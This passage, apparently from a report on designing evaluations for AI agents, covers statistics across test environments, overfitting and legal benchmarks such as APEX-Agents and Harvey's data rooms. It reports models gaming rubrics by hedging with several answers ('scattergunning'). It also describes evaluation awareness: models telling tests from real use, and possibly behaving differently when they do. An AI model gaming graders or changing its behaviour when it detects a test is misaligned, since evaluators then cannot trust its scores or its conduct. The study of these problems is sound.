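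Even when a test has enough environments, the method of calculating confidence intervals matters. Vidgen and colleagues resample tasks, which treats the tasks as independent. Resampling whole environments would account for tasks being grouped by environment.

### Dividing a budget between environments and tasks

For a given number of tasks, a test is most precise when each task has its own environment, but this is rarely the best use of staff time. Preparing a data room takes the law firm's staff days of redaction and checking, while adding a task to a finished room may take an hour or two.

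Suppose each environment costs C to prepare and each task costs c to write and run. A budget of B pays for B/(C + cm) environments with m tasks in each. Substituting this into the variance gives an expression proportional to:

(C + cm) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

A larger m makes each environment more expensive but its average more precise. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the best compromise:

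m = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If an environment costs as much as 20 tasks and ρ is 0.1, the best number of tasks per environment is √(20 × 9), or about 13. With a budget equal to the cost of 400 tasks, the firm could prepare 12 environments with 13 tasks each and get a standard error of 5.2 points at the example's pass rate. The same budget would cover one environment with 380 tasks, for an error of 14.0 points, or 19 environments with one task each, for an error of 10.0 points.

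The firm only needs rough values for the costs and for ρ, because the standard error is within about 3% of its minimum anywhere from 8 to 20 tasks per environment. The best number of tasks rises to 31 if ρ is 0.02 and falls to 7 if ρ is 0.3. It is also lower when environments are cheaper to prepare. If preparing an environment costs no more than writing a task, the best number at a ρ of 0.1 is only three.

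### Comparing two models on the same environments

A firm choosing between two models can compare them more precisely by running both on the same environments and tasks. Miller recommends calculating the difference between the two models' scores on each question, then the standard error of those differences. If a data room is 10 points harder than average for both models, the 10 points cancel. The comparison becomes more precise as the correlation between the models' scores increases. For example, if the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

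Pairing cancels only the environment effects that both models share. In the worked example, the environment effects have a standard deviation of 13.9 points. If both models have effects of that size, with a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the models still varies across environments with a standard deviation of 13.9 × √(2 × 0.2), or 8.8 points. A test in one data room could easily favour the wrong model. Averaging over 12 data rooms reduces this standard deviation to 2.5 points.

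In the multi-turn version of *CRMArena-Pro*, for example, Llama 4 Maverick scored 2.7 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B at the company that sells to businesses, but 5.1 points lower at the company that sells to consumers. The first gap may be due to chance. The second is harder to dismiss, and no number of paired comparisons at the first company would have revealed it.

The law firm can therefore use fewer environments for a comparison than for an absolute score, but it still needs several. Paired differences also need clustered standard errors, and Miller's formula for these gives zero when there is only one environment, for the same reason as before.

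### Tuning an agent to one environment

Everything above assumes that the agent stays the same during testing, but developers read the failures, change the prompt, and test again. If they have only one data room, they may fit the agent to its peculiarities. Suppose that every important contract in the room is in a folder called "Material Contracts". An instruction to read only that folder would raise the score and save money, but it would fail on the next deal, where the seller has scattered the contracts across ten subsidiaries. Datadog's engineers had a similar experience with the feature that worked in a handful of cases but misled their agent in real investigations.

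Training can overfit a model more thoroughly than a prompt can. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. They used five environments, including an online shop, a search engine, a simulated household and a grid world called BabyAI, and trained each model in one environment at a time before testing it in all five. The larger model gained an average of 41 points in the environment it had trained in and 3.4 points in the others.

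Testing on new tasks in the training environment would not have exposed the overfitting to that environment. After training on only the shop's easy tasks, the larger model's score on its hard tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. A developer who had held out only the hard tasks would have concluded that the training generalised very well. But the model trained on all of the shop's tasks gained less than 5 points on average in the other four environments. Detecting this kind of overfitting requires holding out whole environments.

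Xi and colleagues found that training in BabyAI lowered the larger model's score in the shop from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and they found that the model had come to depend on this list, which the shop does not provide. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) describes preliminary experiments with the same general pattern, in which scores in unseen environments fell as scores in the training domain rose.

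The risk to the law firm is smaller than these results suggest, because a shop and a grid world differ in their rules, tools and knowledge, while two data rooms may differ only in their documents. Transfer was also better between similar environments. For example, training with the search engine raised the larger model's score in the shop by 18 points, because the model had learned to write better queries.

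The firm can use the same design on a smaller scale. It could show developers eight of its 12 data rooms and hold back four, then run the original and tuned prompts on all 12 and compare the gain on the eight rooms with the gain on the four. If the tuned prompt gains 15 points on the eight rooms and 2 on the four, the developers have probably fitted it to the rooms they saw. Comparing gains is better than comparing scores because a score from only four rooms has a standard error of about 9 points in the worked example, and much of that error cancels when both prompts run on the same rooms.

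A held-out room loses its value once developers start adjusting the agent based on how it performs there. The firm can then replace that room with the one from the next deal that closes.

### How many environments generalisation needs

Researchers found this problem in video games before they found it in language-model agents. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, 16 simple games in which a program generates the levels. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new levels. Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

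In another experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several levels but learned almost nothing about the game in general, which became clear only when the researchers shuffled the levels.

Variety also helped in more recent experiments with language models. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained four small models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Each environment was a program that could produce an unlimited number of problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. All four models did better on the unseen kinds after training on more kinds. Because even one environment could supply endless problems, the improvement must have come from the variety.

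In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score of tool-using agents on four sets of test tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments increased from 0 to 1,978, with smaller gains after the first 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, with a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. The paper suggests that the later environments may have repeated the tools or task structures of earlier ones. But the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, so its gain would probably have been smaller even if every environment had been equally useful.

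The figures of 10,000, 256 and 500 don't give a general rule, because the unit is different each time. A Procgen level is a new layout in the same game, an environment in *RLVE* is a new kind of puzzle, and one in *Agent-World* has its own tools and data. Most of these experiments also trained small models. A leading model that has already trained on thousands of environments may need far fewer to learn a new domain. The number of environments needed for testing depends instead on ρ and on the precision the tester wants.

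### Data, rules, tools and scale

Deciding how many environments to prepare leaves open how they should differ. For the law firm, there are at least four possibilities:

| What differs | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Another company's contracts, with its own names and filing habits | Whether the agent copes with unfamiliar documents |
| Rules | A purchase of assets instead of shares | Whether the agent notices that a ban on assigning contracts now matters |
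| Tools | Another data-room product, with a different search function | Whether the agent can work with unfamiliar software |
| Scale | 7,500 documents instead of 75 | Whether the agent can find what it needs when it can't read everything |

Researchers distinguish new tasks from new environments in different ways. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) counts a change of goal, constraint or starting condition as a new task if the tools, the effects of actions and what the agent can observe stay the same. By that definition, a dozen data rooms in the same software would be one environment. The standard error calculation should still count each room as a separate environment, because the documents in a room can make all its tasks easier or harder together.

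A large experiment by Apple compared some of these kinds of variety. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, had a language model write 64 applications, such as shops and fitness trackers, with 10,472 functions for agents to use. Their software could separately vary the number of applications, the number of tasks per application, the number of different databases per task, and the amount of irrelevant data in each database. They generated 458,752 tasks, trained 849 models on different mixtures, and tested the models on other researchers' benchmarks.

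With a small budget of tasks, new tasks in the same applications helped more. As the budget grew, adding applications or repeating the same tasks with different databases became better. Irrelevant data also helped more at larger budgets. A formula that accounted for the mixture predicted the scores of the training runs with the largest budgets with an average error of 0.03 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.17 for a formula that used only the number of tasks.

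The experiment is about what models learn from, not how precisely a test measures them, and it didn't vary rules separately. Still, it is good evidence that the same task can add something new when the data is different. The law firm could ask the same question, such as which contracts contain a change-of-control clause, in all of its data rooms.

The firm should vary whatever will change in production. Documents and scale change with every deal. The tools will probably change too, since each seller can choose its own data-room software. A company whose agent works only in its own system could use the same tools in every environment.

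It also matters whether the features vary separately or together. To find out why an agent fails in large rooms, the firm should add documents to one room and keep everything else fixed. To estimate how the agent will do on average, it should keep the combinations of features found in real deals, as Brunswik wanted experimenters to do, since large deals may also have older contracts and more foreign subsidiaries than small ones.

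### Do generated environments add variety?

If a language model can write environments cheaply, then under the cost rule it makes sense to make many of them. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes software that turns a plain-language request into a working test for personal-assistant agents. A language model writes the task, chooses the tools, fills in the starting data and sets the scoring. A second stage checks that the test is complete and solvable. The researchers used it to produce 1,040 environments for $80 in model fees.

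Each of these environments contains one task with its own starting data. With one task per environment, the formula gives the ideal design effect of 1, but it assumes that the environments are independent samples of the deployment population. These environments have a lot in common. Most of them use the same 15 services, such as mail, a calendar and a customer database, and the same procedure generated them all. Other generated collections have many tasks in each environment. *EnvSched* (2026) lists one with 191 environments and about 7,000 task scenarios, and Szot and colleagues have hundreds of thousands of tasks in their 64 applications.

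The variance model can represent this by adding a generator effect, the amount by which a particular procedure makes all its environments easier or harder than real ones. A suite from one generator contains only one draw of that effect, which is the same problem as relying on a single data room. If generators typically make tests 8 points too easy or too hard, the error stays at about 8 points whether the suite has 100 tests or 100,000.

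The results show signs of such an effect. The simulated services return random errors on a quarter of calls, and every model and harness in the main tests scored a perfect 100 for recovering from them. Because the errors are random, repeating the call usually works. Production faults are more varied, and persistent faults cut agents' scores by more than half in the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their services lack the login steps, usage limits and changing data formats of real ones, and that an agent might do well by exploiting the services' predictability.

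The suite does have some variety. On one combination of services, scores ranged from 10% to 71% depending on the agent harness, a much wider spread than in the overall averages. More tests also reduce chance variation. The researchers made a smaller suite of 104 tests and describe its scores as within 2% of the full suite's for every model and harness, but their own results contradict this. MiniMax M2.5 scored 43.6 on the full suite and 51.4 on the smaller one, while MiniMax M2.7 scored 49.4 and 44.9, which reversed their order.

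A generator's ability to produce useful variety probably depends on how much its designers control. Zeng and colleagues tried using leading models of 2025 to write their environments, but struggled to get valid and diverse problems without human help, and built all 400 environments by hand. A year later, Szot and colleagues generated theirs automatically while deliberately varying the tools and databases. Models trained on these environments scored an average of 30.5 points higher across three outside benchmarks than models trained on an earlier large collection. This gain would be hard to explain if the environments had all been copies of one template.

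The law firm could check a generator against its own closed matters by running the same agent in a dozen generated data rooms and a dozen real ones, with the same kinds of question in each. If the agent's average score varies by 18 points between real rooms but only 12 between generated ones, the generated rooms are probably variations on one room, because chance alone would produce a 12-point spread with 13 tasks per room. If the spread is similar but the generated rooms are easier on average, the firm can still use them to compare agents during development and keep the real ones for estimating how an agent will do on the next deal.

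## Test environments for legal work

The law firm can build on existing work. In 2026, two companies published large sets of test environments for legal agents. Mercor hires experts to write tests and training tasks for AI developers, and Harvey sells AI agents to law firms. Mercor had professionals act out projects and kept the files. Harvey generated data rooms that imitate real acquisitions, and later generated the records of a whole law firm. Each method captures some of the ways legal data varies and misses others.

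### How legal data sets differ

The law depends on the jurisdiction. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) lists LawBench and LexEval as broad tests of Chinese law, and LegalBench as a test of common-law reasoning. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes a simulated court that uses 420 Chinese judgments. A high score on any of these is weak evidence of performance in another legal system. A single data room can also involve several legal systems. If the target company has subsidiaries in Germany and New York, two clauses with the same wording may have different effects.

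A model may be stronger in one area of legal practice than another. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) divided Harvey's tasks into three groups of practice areas and found that a different model led in each. GPT-5.5 led on regulated and emerging-company work, although it passed only 2.1% of tasks overall, compared with 7.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With so few passes, its lead may depend on a handful of tasks. Still, a firm choosing an agent for tax work shouldn't rely on its score on mergers.

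The right answer can also depend on whom the lawyer represents. Pereyra (2026), in *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence*, explains that in an acquisition agreement the seller guarantees certain facts about the company and lists the known problems it won't be liable for. A buyer's lawyer who finds an unpaid tax bill will want a lower price or a promise of compensation, while a seller's lawyer will want the bill on the list. A memo that gives one client good advice from these documents would therefore be a bad memo for the other.

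Firms have their own conventions, such as a memo template or a scale for rating risks. An agent that doesn't follow them can analyse a contract correctly and still produce a memo that a partner has to rewrite.

The number of documents changes how an agent does the work. One of Harvey's early tasks has eight important contracts and some other files, which an agent can read from start to finish. One of its later data rooms has more than 3,500 documents, too many to fit in a model's context.

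The hardest problems to find may not be in any one document. In one of Pereyra's examples, nothing in the data room proves that the company owns or leases certain key offices. The agent can't find a missing lease by searching, so it has to know that there should be one. In another example, the company takes a risky view of copyleft licences, which can require a company that builds on free software to publish its own code. The agent has to combine several memos from the company's lawyers with the company's technical specifications to discover this.

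### Projects acted out by professionals

Mercor published the APEX-Agents benchmark in January 2026. To build it, Vidgen and colleagues gave teams of lawyers, bankers and consultants a scenario and assigned them roles such as partner or associate, with one person playing the customer. Over five to ten days, the teams exchanged emails, did research and produced finished documents. Their files became the benchmark's 33 test environments. Most involve invented companies, but nine put real companies in fictional situations. Twelve of the environments are for law, and these hold 161 files on average.

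The agent gets nine applications with a total of 63 tools. The applications cover mail, chat, a calendar, a file system, documents, spreadsheets, presentations, PDFs and running code. Web search is off so that other testers can reproduce the results. The files contain everything the agent needs, and it is instructed not to ask for help or clarification. The agent therefore never has to ask the seller for a missing lease, though such requests are a routine part of due diligence.

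The lawyers expected the 160 law tasks to take an experienced colleague 2.4 hours on average. Of these tasks, 47 are legal research, 30 are contract review and 18 are due diligence. In an example from Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*, the agent has to calculate two companies' maximum liability under the US Oil Pollution Act after a shipping accident, using a claim summary, the law and a survey of the ship. The three rubric criteria are the exact figure for each company and the conclusion that the two figures are equal.

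Vidgen and colleagues based the tasks partly on a survey of working professionals, including 92 lawyers. The lawyers spent about 25% of their core working time on research and 11% in contact with customers. Research tasks make up 29% of the law tasks, close to their share of lawyers' time, but no task includes a live customer. Only 20 of the law tasks require a document, and the rest require just a written message.

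A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the agent's output against each criterion separately, and the agent passes a task only if its output meets every criterion. Its judgements matched those of experts in 98.5% of 747 cases. To check the tasks, experts who hadn't worked on them did 96 of the benchmark's 480 from scratch and found a minor problem in a tenth of those 96.

Gemini 3 Flash also had the highest first score on the law tasks, passing 25.9%. Gemini 3 Pro passed 23.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 20.2% and GPT-5.2 18.9%. GPT-5 tied for first place on the banking tasks with 27.3% but passed only 15.3% of the law tasks, so a law firm relying on its banking score would have overestimated its performance on legal work.

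These scores probably understate what the models could do on ordinary legal work, because the experts revised their tasks after seeing how GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered early drafts of them. Revising tasks this way tends to favor ones that current models fail. It may also have put those three models at a disadvantage. The two highest scorers across all professions, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, weren't among the three, though they may also have been better models.

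The published confidence intervals are too narrow for claims about new projects because they come from resampling tasks rather than environments. Gemini 3 Flash's overall score of 24.0% has a published interval of 20.7% to 27.3%. If the intraclass correlation is 0.1, accounting for the grouping of tasks within environments widens that interval to roughly 19% to 29%.

### Hedged answers and hidden preferences

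In July 2026, Mercor discovered that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "scattergunning". It works because a criterion that checks whether the right figure appears is met even if wrong figures appear beside it. The new version of APEX-Agents, released in September, includes an instruction not to do this. A new grader, based on a DeepSeek model, gives no credit for a criterion if the agent hedged on it.

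Penalising hedged answers is fair only if each question has a single right answer. Mercor's experts therefore audited the tasks three times and kept 80 for each profession. Where the answer depended on a preference or convention, they put that information in emails, spreadsheets and other files instead of the prompt. The agent's instructions mention that it may find context there. In the fictional law firm, the equivalent would be a partner's email from last month asking the team to ignore contracts worth less than $50,000.

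Agents differed widely in how often they searched the messages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 93.1% of runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Kimi K3 did much better in the runs where it searched. The change makes the benchmark a better test of whether agents follow a firm's conventions, a feature that designers can easily leave out when they write complete instructions.

The new version is a worse test of how agents handle real ambiguity, because Mercor has tried to remove ambiguity from the tasks. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that giving more than one answer is arguably correct when information is missing. Contracts often have two reasonable readings, and a client pays its lawyer to point that out. An agent trained to succeed on these tasks might learn to pick one reading and not mention the other.

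The new grader, which checks for hedging, also rejects more correct work. Its false negative rate on a sample of criteria was 8.0%, up from 5.3% for a grader without that check. The law tasks now have 4.65 criteria on average, according to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*. If the grader wrongly rejected 8.0% of correct work on each criterion independently, a perfect agent would pass about 0.92<sup>4.65</sup>, or 68%, of the law tasks. The best agents have since scored higher, so the errors must be rarer than in the sample or concentrated in a few tasks.

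Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* listed the law scores just before the new version came out, without stating whether they are for whole tasks or for the average share of criteria met. The law scores by version are:

| Date in 2026 | Version | Law tasks | Highest law scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Original | 160 | Gemini 3 Flash 25.9%, Gemini 3 Pro 23.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 20.2% (whole tasks) |
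| Early September | Probably the original | 160 | GPT-6 Astra 67.9%, Claude Fable 5 67.4%, Claude Opus 5 66.5% (measure not stated) |
| October | Probably 1.1 | 80 | GPT-6 Astra 73.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 71.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 71.2% (whole tasks) |

The October figures come from a Mercor page that still describes 160 tasks but names the harness used for version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 67.9% to 73.4%, but this doesn't show that the model improved, because the tasks and the grader changed, and perhaps the measure too. The gaps between the top models' October scores could easily be due to chance.

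Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives newer scores for the three professions combined. Gemini 4 Carbon led in November with 84.2%. Qwen4 Max has the best score, 59.1%, in Artificial Analysis' separate implementation, the *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*. The two lists cover different models, and the testers may have used different harnesses and task versions.

Version 1.1 rightly keeps all 12 law environments while halving the number of law tasks. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, halving the tasks in each environment raises the standard error by about 18%, compared with 41% if the tasks were independent.

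### One matter for each task

Each task in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark has its own documents. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes the first version, which has 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. The builders started from real matters that practising lawyers had handled and divided them into jobs that a junior lawyer might receive. Each instruction is about fifty words long and reads like a request from a partner. The agent must find what it needs in the matter's files and produce a finished document.

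One task concerns the fictional $458 million purchase of Crestview Software Solutions. The agent has to find the change-of-control clauses in a small data room, assess the risk to the deal and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The files contain nine planted issues. The rubric has 57 criteria, including whether the memo totals the financial exposure and reconciles conflicting definitions of a change of control.

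An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. In Vals AI's November run of 120 private tasks, the leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.30% of the criteria but passed only 27.08% of the tasks. The first public version had about 60 criteria per task. An agent that met each of 60 criteria independently 96.3% of the time would pass 0.963<sup>60</sup>, or about 10%, of the tasks. The actual rate is higher, so the failures must be concentrated in some tasks. APEX-Agents has only 4.65 criteria per task, for which the same calculation gives 84%. Rubric length could therefore explain much of the gap between scores on the two benchmarks, though one criterion in APEX-Agents may require more work than one in Harvey's.

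Long rubrics also magnify small mistakes in a test. Harvey has since removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no agent could meet them. If each criterion was in a different task, 14% of the tasks were impossible to pass before the change. Vals AI found another fault, specific to legal work. Lawyers mark their changes to a contract so that the other side can see them. The software that read the agents' documents dropped these marks before grading, so an agent could have edited a contract properly and received no credit.

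Artificial Analysis changed what counts as a pass. Its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* checks each document against its sources and gives no credit for a task if the agent invented something important. In Vals AI's run, Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 23.3% of tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.3%. In Artificial Analysis' run, which included the check for invented material, GPT-6.2 Astra led by 15.0% to 13.1%. Muse Wonder Full made 0.62 serious inventions per task, about ten times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra. The two testers also used different graders and harnesses, so the check may not explain the whole reversal. The Artificial Analysis ranking is more useful to a firm that has to answer to clients for invented clauses.

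### Data rooms that imitate real deals

A matter with a few dozen files is too small to test whether an agent can review a large acquisition. In July 2026, Harvey added synthetic data rooms, each loosely modelled on the industry, size and deal type of a real acquisition. The one Pereyra describes in detail belongs to Sentinel Cloud Security, a fictional company that Helios Cloud Holdings wants to buy. The deal is loosely modelled on Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, and the data room has more than 3,500 documents with about 45 million tokens of text.

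The agent has to produce the whole due diligence memo. The builders planted dozens of issues in the documents. Some are clauses that an agent can spot in a single contract, while others are missing files or problems spread across several documents. A grader checks the memo against hundreds of criteria that cover both the findings and the recommended response.

Pereyra doesn't say how many rooms there are. Harvey's *Post-Training RLM Agents for End-to-End M&A Diligence*, published in September, reports results on 50 rooms held out from training and on a separate set of 20, which suggests at least 70 exist. It doesn't state how many are public. The largest rooms have about 5,000 documents and 80 million tokens.

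In the benchmark's standard harness, seven models met 23.3% of the criteria on average, and no model met every criterion in any room. The models failed mainly because they hardly read the documents. No run covered more than 1% of a room, and most covered less than 0.5%. The models searched for keywords, opened a few files and started writing.

Harvey then tried a harness that divides up the reading, much as a team of lawyers would. The software loads the whole room into a programming environment. One agent plans the review, sends portions of the documents to other agents to read, and writes the memo from their findings. Most runs covered nearly the whole room, and the average score rose to 62.4%. For Claude Opus 5, the score rose by 35 points while the cost per room fell from about $18 to about $7. A firm that tested these models only in the standard harness could have wrongly concluded that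 they weren't ready for due diligence.

The choice of rooms can greatly affect a model's score. With the new harness, GLM-5.2 scored 65.4% on the set of 50 rooms and 46.1% on the set of 20. Harvey doesn't explain the difference. Part of the gap may be chance, because GLM-5.2 sometimes stopped early, but a firm would have judged the model quite differently depending on which set it used.

Harvey also trained a small Qwen model to direct the other agents. Its score on the 50 held-out rooms rose from 29.9% to 63.0%, so the model didn't simply memorise the rooms it trained on. But the held-out rooms are also synthetic, so the model may have learned patterns specific to Harvey's generated documents, such as where planted issues tend to appear. It's unclear from these results how much of the gain would carry over to a real company's data room.

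### A synthetic law firm

Lawyers also search their firm's old files, for example to learn what terms a client accepted in earlier deals. In August 2026, Harvey released a test of this kind of work. *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) describes Calderwood & Harkness, a fictional firm with 46 clients and 266 matters in 15 practice areas. The firm's 9,288 files contain 108 million tokens, and each of the test's 250 tasks runs against all the files.

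Nobody could read that much text to write an answer key, so the builders worked in the other direction:

1. They wrote a short specification for each matter, of around 1,000 tokens. It names the client, outlines the project and lists facts that the files must contain. One fact might be that the buyer held back 10% of the price in escrow, and another that a lawsuit ended in a settlement.
2. Software turned the specification into between 10 and 200 documents, and tied each fact to particular documents.
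3. The builders wrote questions about combinations of facts, and computed the answers from the specifications.
4. The agent receives only the documents and has to recover the facts from them.

Suppose the agent has to find every acquisition with a 10% escrow and a two-year ban on competing with the buyer. The builders can find the matching matters in the specifications, which total about 270,000 tokens, while the agent has to search a collection 400 times as long. A lawyer can also check a short specification much more easily than a folder of 200 documents.

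This method's weakness is that the answer key includes only the facts in the specifications. If the software added a 10% escrow to a matter whose specification doesn't mention one, an agent that found it would lose credit for a correct answer. Pereyra and Grupen don't report how often this happens.

In tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each met about half of the criteria and took at least five minutes per task. The models mostly reasoned correctly about what they found, but stopped searching too soon. The share of tasks they completed in full dropped to zero as the number of items required in an answer increased. The same weakness appeared in the data rooms, and a small environment would have hidden it.

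### What each design can show

| | APEX-Agents 1.1, law | Harvey's data rooms | Calderwood & Harkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 12 projects | 50 in the main results | 1 firm |
| Size of each | About 161 files | Up to 5,000 documents | 9,288 files |
| Origin of the documents | Professionals acting out a project | Software, loosely following real deals | Software, from short specifications |
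| Suited to testing | Whether an agent finds and follows preferences in messages and files | Whether an agent reviews a large room thoroughly | Whether an agent finds every relevant item in a firm's past work |
| Main gap | Large volumes and missing documents | Real companies' untidy records | Variation between firms |

APEX-Agents probably has the most lifelike messages, because people wrote them while trying to finish a project. A team working that way couldn't produce 3,500 documents in ten days. Generated data rooms can be as large as the designer wants and contain issues with known answers, but the designer has to anticipate every kind of untidiness.

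Calderwood & Harkness has more matters than the other designs, but all of its tasks share the same folders, clients and writing style, so for a company that wants to sell an agent to many law firms it is still a single environment. Its advantage is that the files stay the same from task to task, so it can test whether an agent benefits from building an index once and reusing it, as long as the agent's memory isn't wiped after every task.

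Unlike the three designs, J1-EVAL, a benchmark described in *Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning* (2026), includes simulated participants whom the agent must question over several turns to draw out the facts. Its six scenarios range from answering questions and advising a client to drafting a complaint or a defence and taking part in civil and criminal trials. LegalAgentBench tests how agents use tools in Chinese law. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) fills another gap by requiring agents to find the relevant US law themselves instead of working from a fixed set of files.

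### The builders' commercial interests

Mercor and Harvey make money from the activities their benchmarks measure. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's customers include Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it ranks, and that its annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June. Mercor also licenses more than 50,000 tasks as training data. On the page where it ranks models for legal work, it advertises its network of lawyers as a way to bridge the gap between AI output and finished work, so it benefits if that gap looks large.

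Harvey was valued at $11 billion when it launched its benchmark, according to LawNext (2026). It has an incentive to show that general models do badly on legal work on their own and much better with the kind of harness and training it develops. Harvey also trains its own legal model, Tenet, and has published Tenet's results on held-out tasks from the benchmark.

Harvey and Mercor aren't independent of each other either. Harvey helped develop APEX-Agents, and Mercor contributed to Harvey's benchmark. In Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, a speaker from Harvey describes working with Mercor to produce larger data sets, particularly for training. The speaker also says that synthetic data is a way to get started, but that "synthetic data alone isn't good enough".

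The results may still be right despite these interests. Both companies have released tasks and code that others can inspect, and the runs by Vals AI and Artificial Analysis are a useful check on the scores. But the outside testers use Harvey's tasks and rubrics, so they can't establish whether the tasks resemble a law firm's real work. A firm can check that by having its own lawyers do a few of the tasks.

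### The firm's own set of environments

The fictional law firm uses the public benchmarks to shortlist three or four agents, then tests them in its own data rooms. It chooses 12 rooms with 13 tasks each, 156 in total, based on the earlier estimates of cost and intraclass correlation.

The data rooms come from the last 12 acquisitions the firm handled whose clients agree to let it use their documents. Choosing the most interesting deals would give too much weight to rare problems. The firm replaces names and sensitive figures but keeps the scans, misleading titles and duplicate files.

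One task in each room is a full review that ends in a memo. Nine are questions that the firm asks in every deal, such as which contracts have a change-of-control clause. The other three concern issues that the firm plants. In one room, a lawyer might add a termination right to a customer contract, remove the lease for the main office, and put a letter changing a loan agreement's definition of "control" in a distant folder. As at Calderwood & Harkness, a short specification records each planted issue and the documents it affects.

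The planted issues are useful because the firm's old memos, which serve as the answer key, contain only the problems its lawyers noticed. When an agent reports something else, a lawyer has to check whether the agent is wrong or the original team missed a real problem. The firm already knows the answer for each planted issue, but it should report those results separately because planted issues may be easier to spot than natural ones.

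| Treatment | Feature | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies | Target company and documents | 12 past acquisitions | Every deal brings new documents |
| Varies | Form of the deal and jurisdiction | The mix found in those deals | Both affect which clauses matter |
| Varies | Volume | From 70 to 3,000 documents | Agents that do well in small rooms may read too little of large ones |
| Varies | Data-room software | The two products that sellers use most | The seller chooses the software |
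| Varies | Planted issues | One in a single document, one missing file and one spread across several documents per room | Agents may find one kind and miss another |
| Fixed | Client's side | Always the buyer | The firm's clients buy companies |
| Fixed | Firm's conventions | Current memo template, with preferences in emails and past memos | The agent will work for one firm |
| Fixed | Agent harness and computing limits | Same as in production | Either can change the score or the ranking |
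| Fixed | Standard questions | The same nine in every room | Differences between rooms are easier to interpret |
| Held out | Four most recent rooms | Developers never see the documents or results | They show whether tuning carries over to new deals |
| Held out | Planted issues in those four rooms | Written by lawyers who don't work on the agent | Developers can't tune the agent to expect them |

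Holding out the most recent data rooms copies the order of events in production, where the agent learns from past deals and then works on a new one. If all four held-out rooms are from small share purchases, the firm should swap one for a large room and another for an asset purchase. Otherwise it won't know whether its changes help with large rooms or asset purchases.

To isolate the effect of volume, the firm also repeats the same questions after adding 3,000 irrelevant documents to a development room of 300. The new documents can be generated, since they only have to be plausible enough that the agent can't dismiss them at a glance. If the score falls sharply, the firm should first check how many documents the agent opened, before blaming the model's legal reasoning.

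For the question about change-of-control clauses, an agent should pass only if it finds them all, because the lawyers will rely on the list being complete. The full review doesn't have to be perfect, because a lawyer will edit the memo anyway, and a pass mark of 100% would hide useful differences between agents. So the firm instead records the share of serious issues the agent found, the number of false ones it reported and how much of the data room it read. Counting false reports prevents an agent from scoring well by listing every possible risk.

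Most of the budget will go to lawyers for preparing the documents and checking the grading. Five full reviews of all 12 rooms would cost only $1,080 at $18 per review, the higher of Harvey's two figures for Claude Opus 5.

The set fits the firm's present work and will need to change when that work does. Harvey extended its own benchmark to contracting by in-house lawyers in June 2026, because their work differs from a law firm's. If the fictional firm began to represent sellers, it could reuse its 12 data rooms but would need new tasks and rubrics, because the right advice about the same contract would often be different for a seller.

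## Whether the tested model can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. The law firm replaces names and sensitive figures before it uses an old deal as a test. If it calls every target "Company A" and gives every contact an address at example.com, the model may conclude that the deal isn't real, even though the environment still works like production and the agent has to search, read and compare the same contracts.

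Being recognizable as a test is a separate kind of mismatch because the cue that reveals the test may have nothing to do with the work. For example, a placeholder name doesn't change how hard a contract is to review, and it matters only if the model behaves differently after noticing it. Such cues can be small. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes a coding agent that came across an invented version identifier and remarked that it looked like a "fake mocked value". In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, a model sorted transcripts into tests and real use largely by format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file named solution.py.

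### Ability and choice

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether the law firm's agent can find every change-of-control clause. A propensity test measures how a model chooses to behave when it could do otherwise, such as whether the agent would message the seller without permission to meet a deadline.

Models can easily recognise both capability tests and tests for scheming. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The groups included software repair, competition mathematics and tests for scheming.

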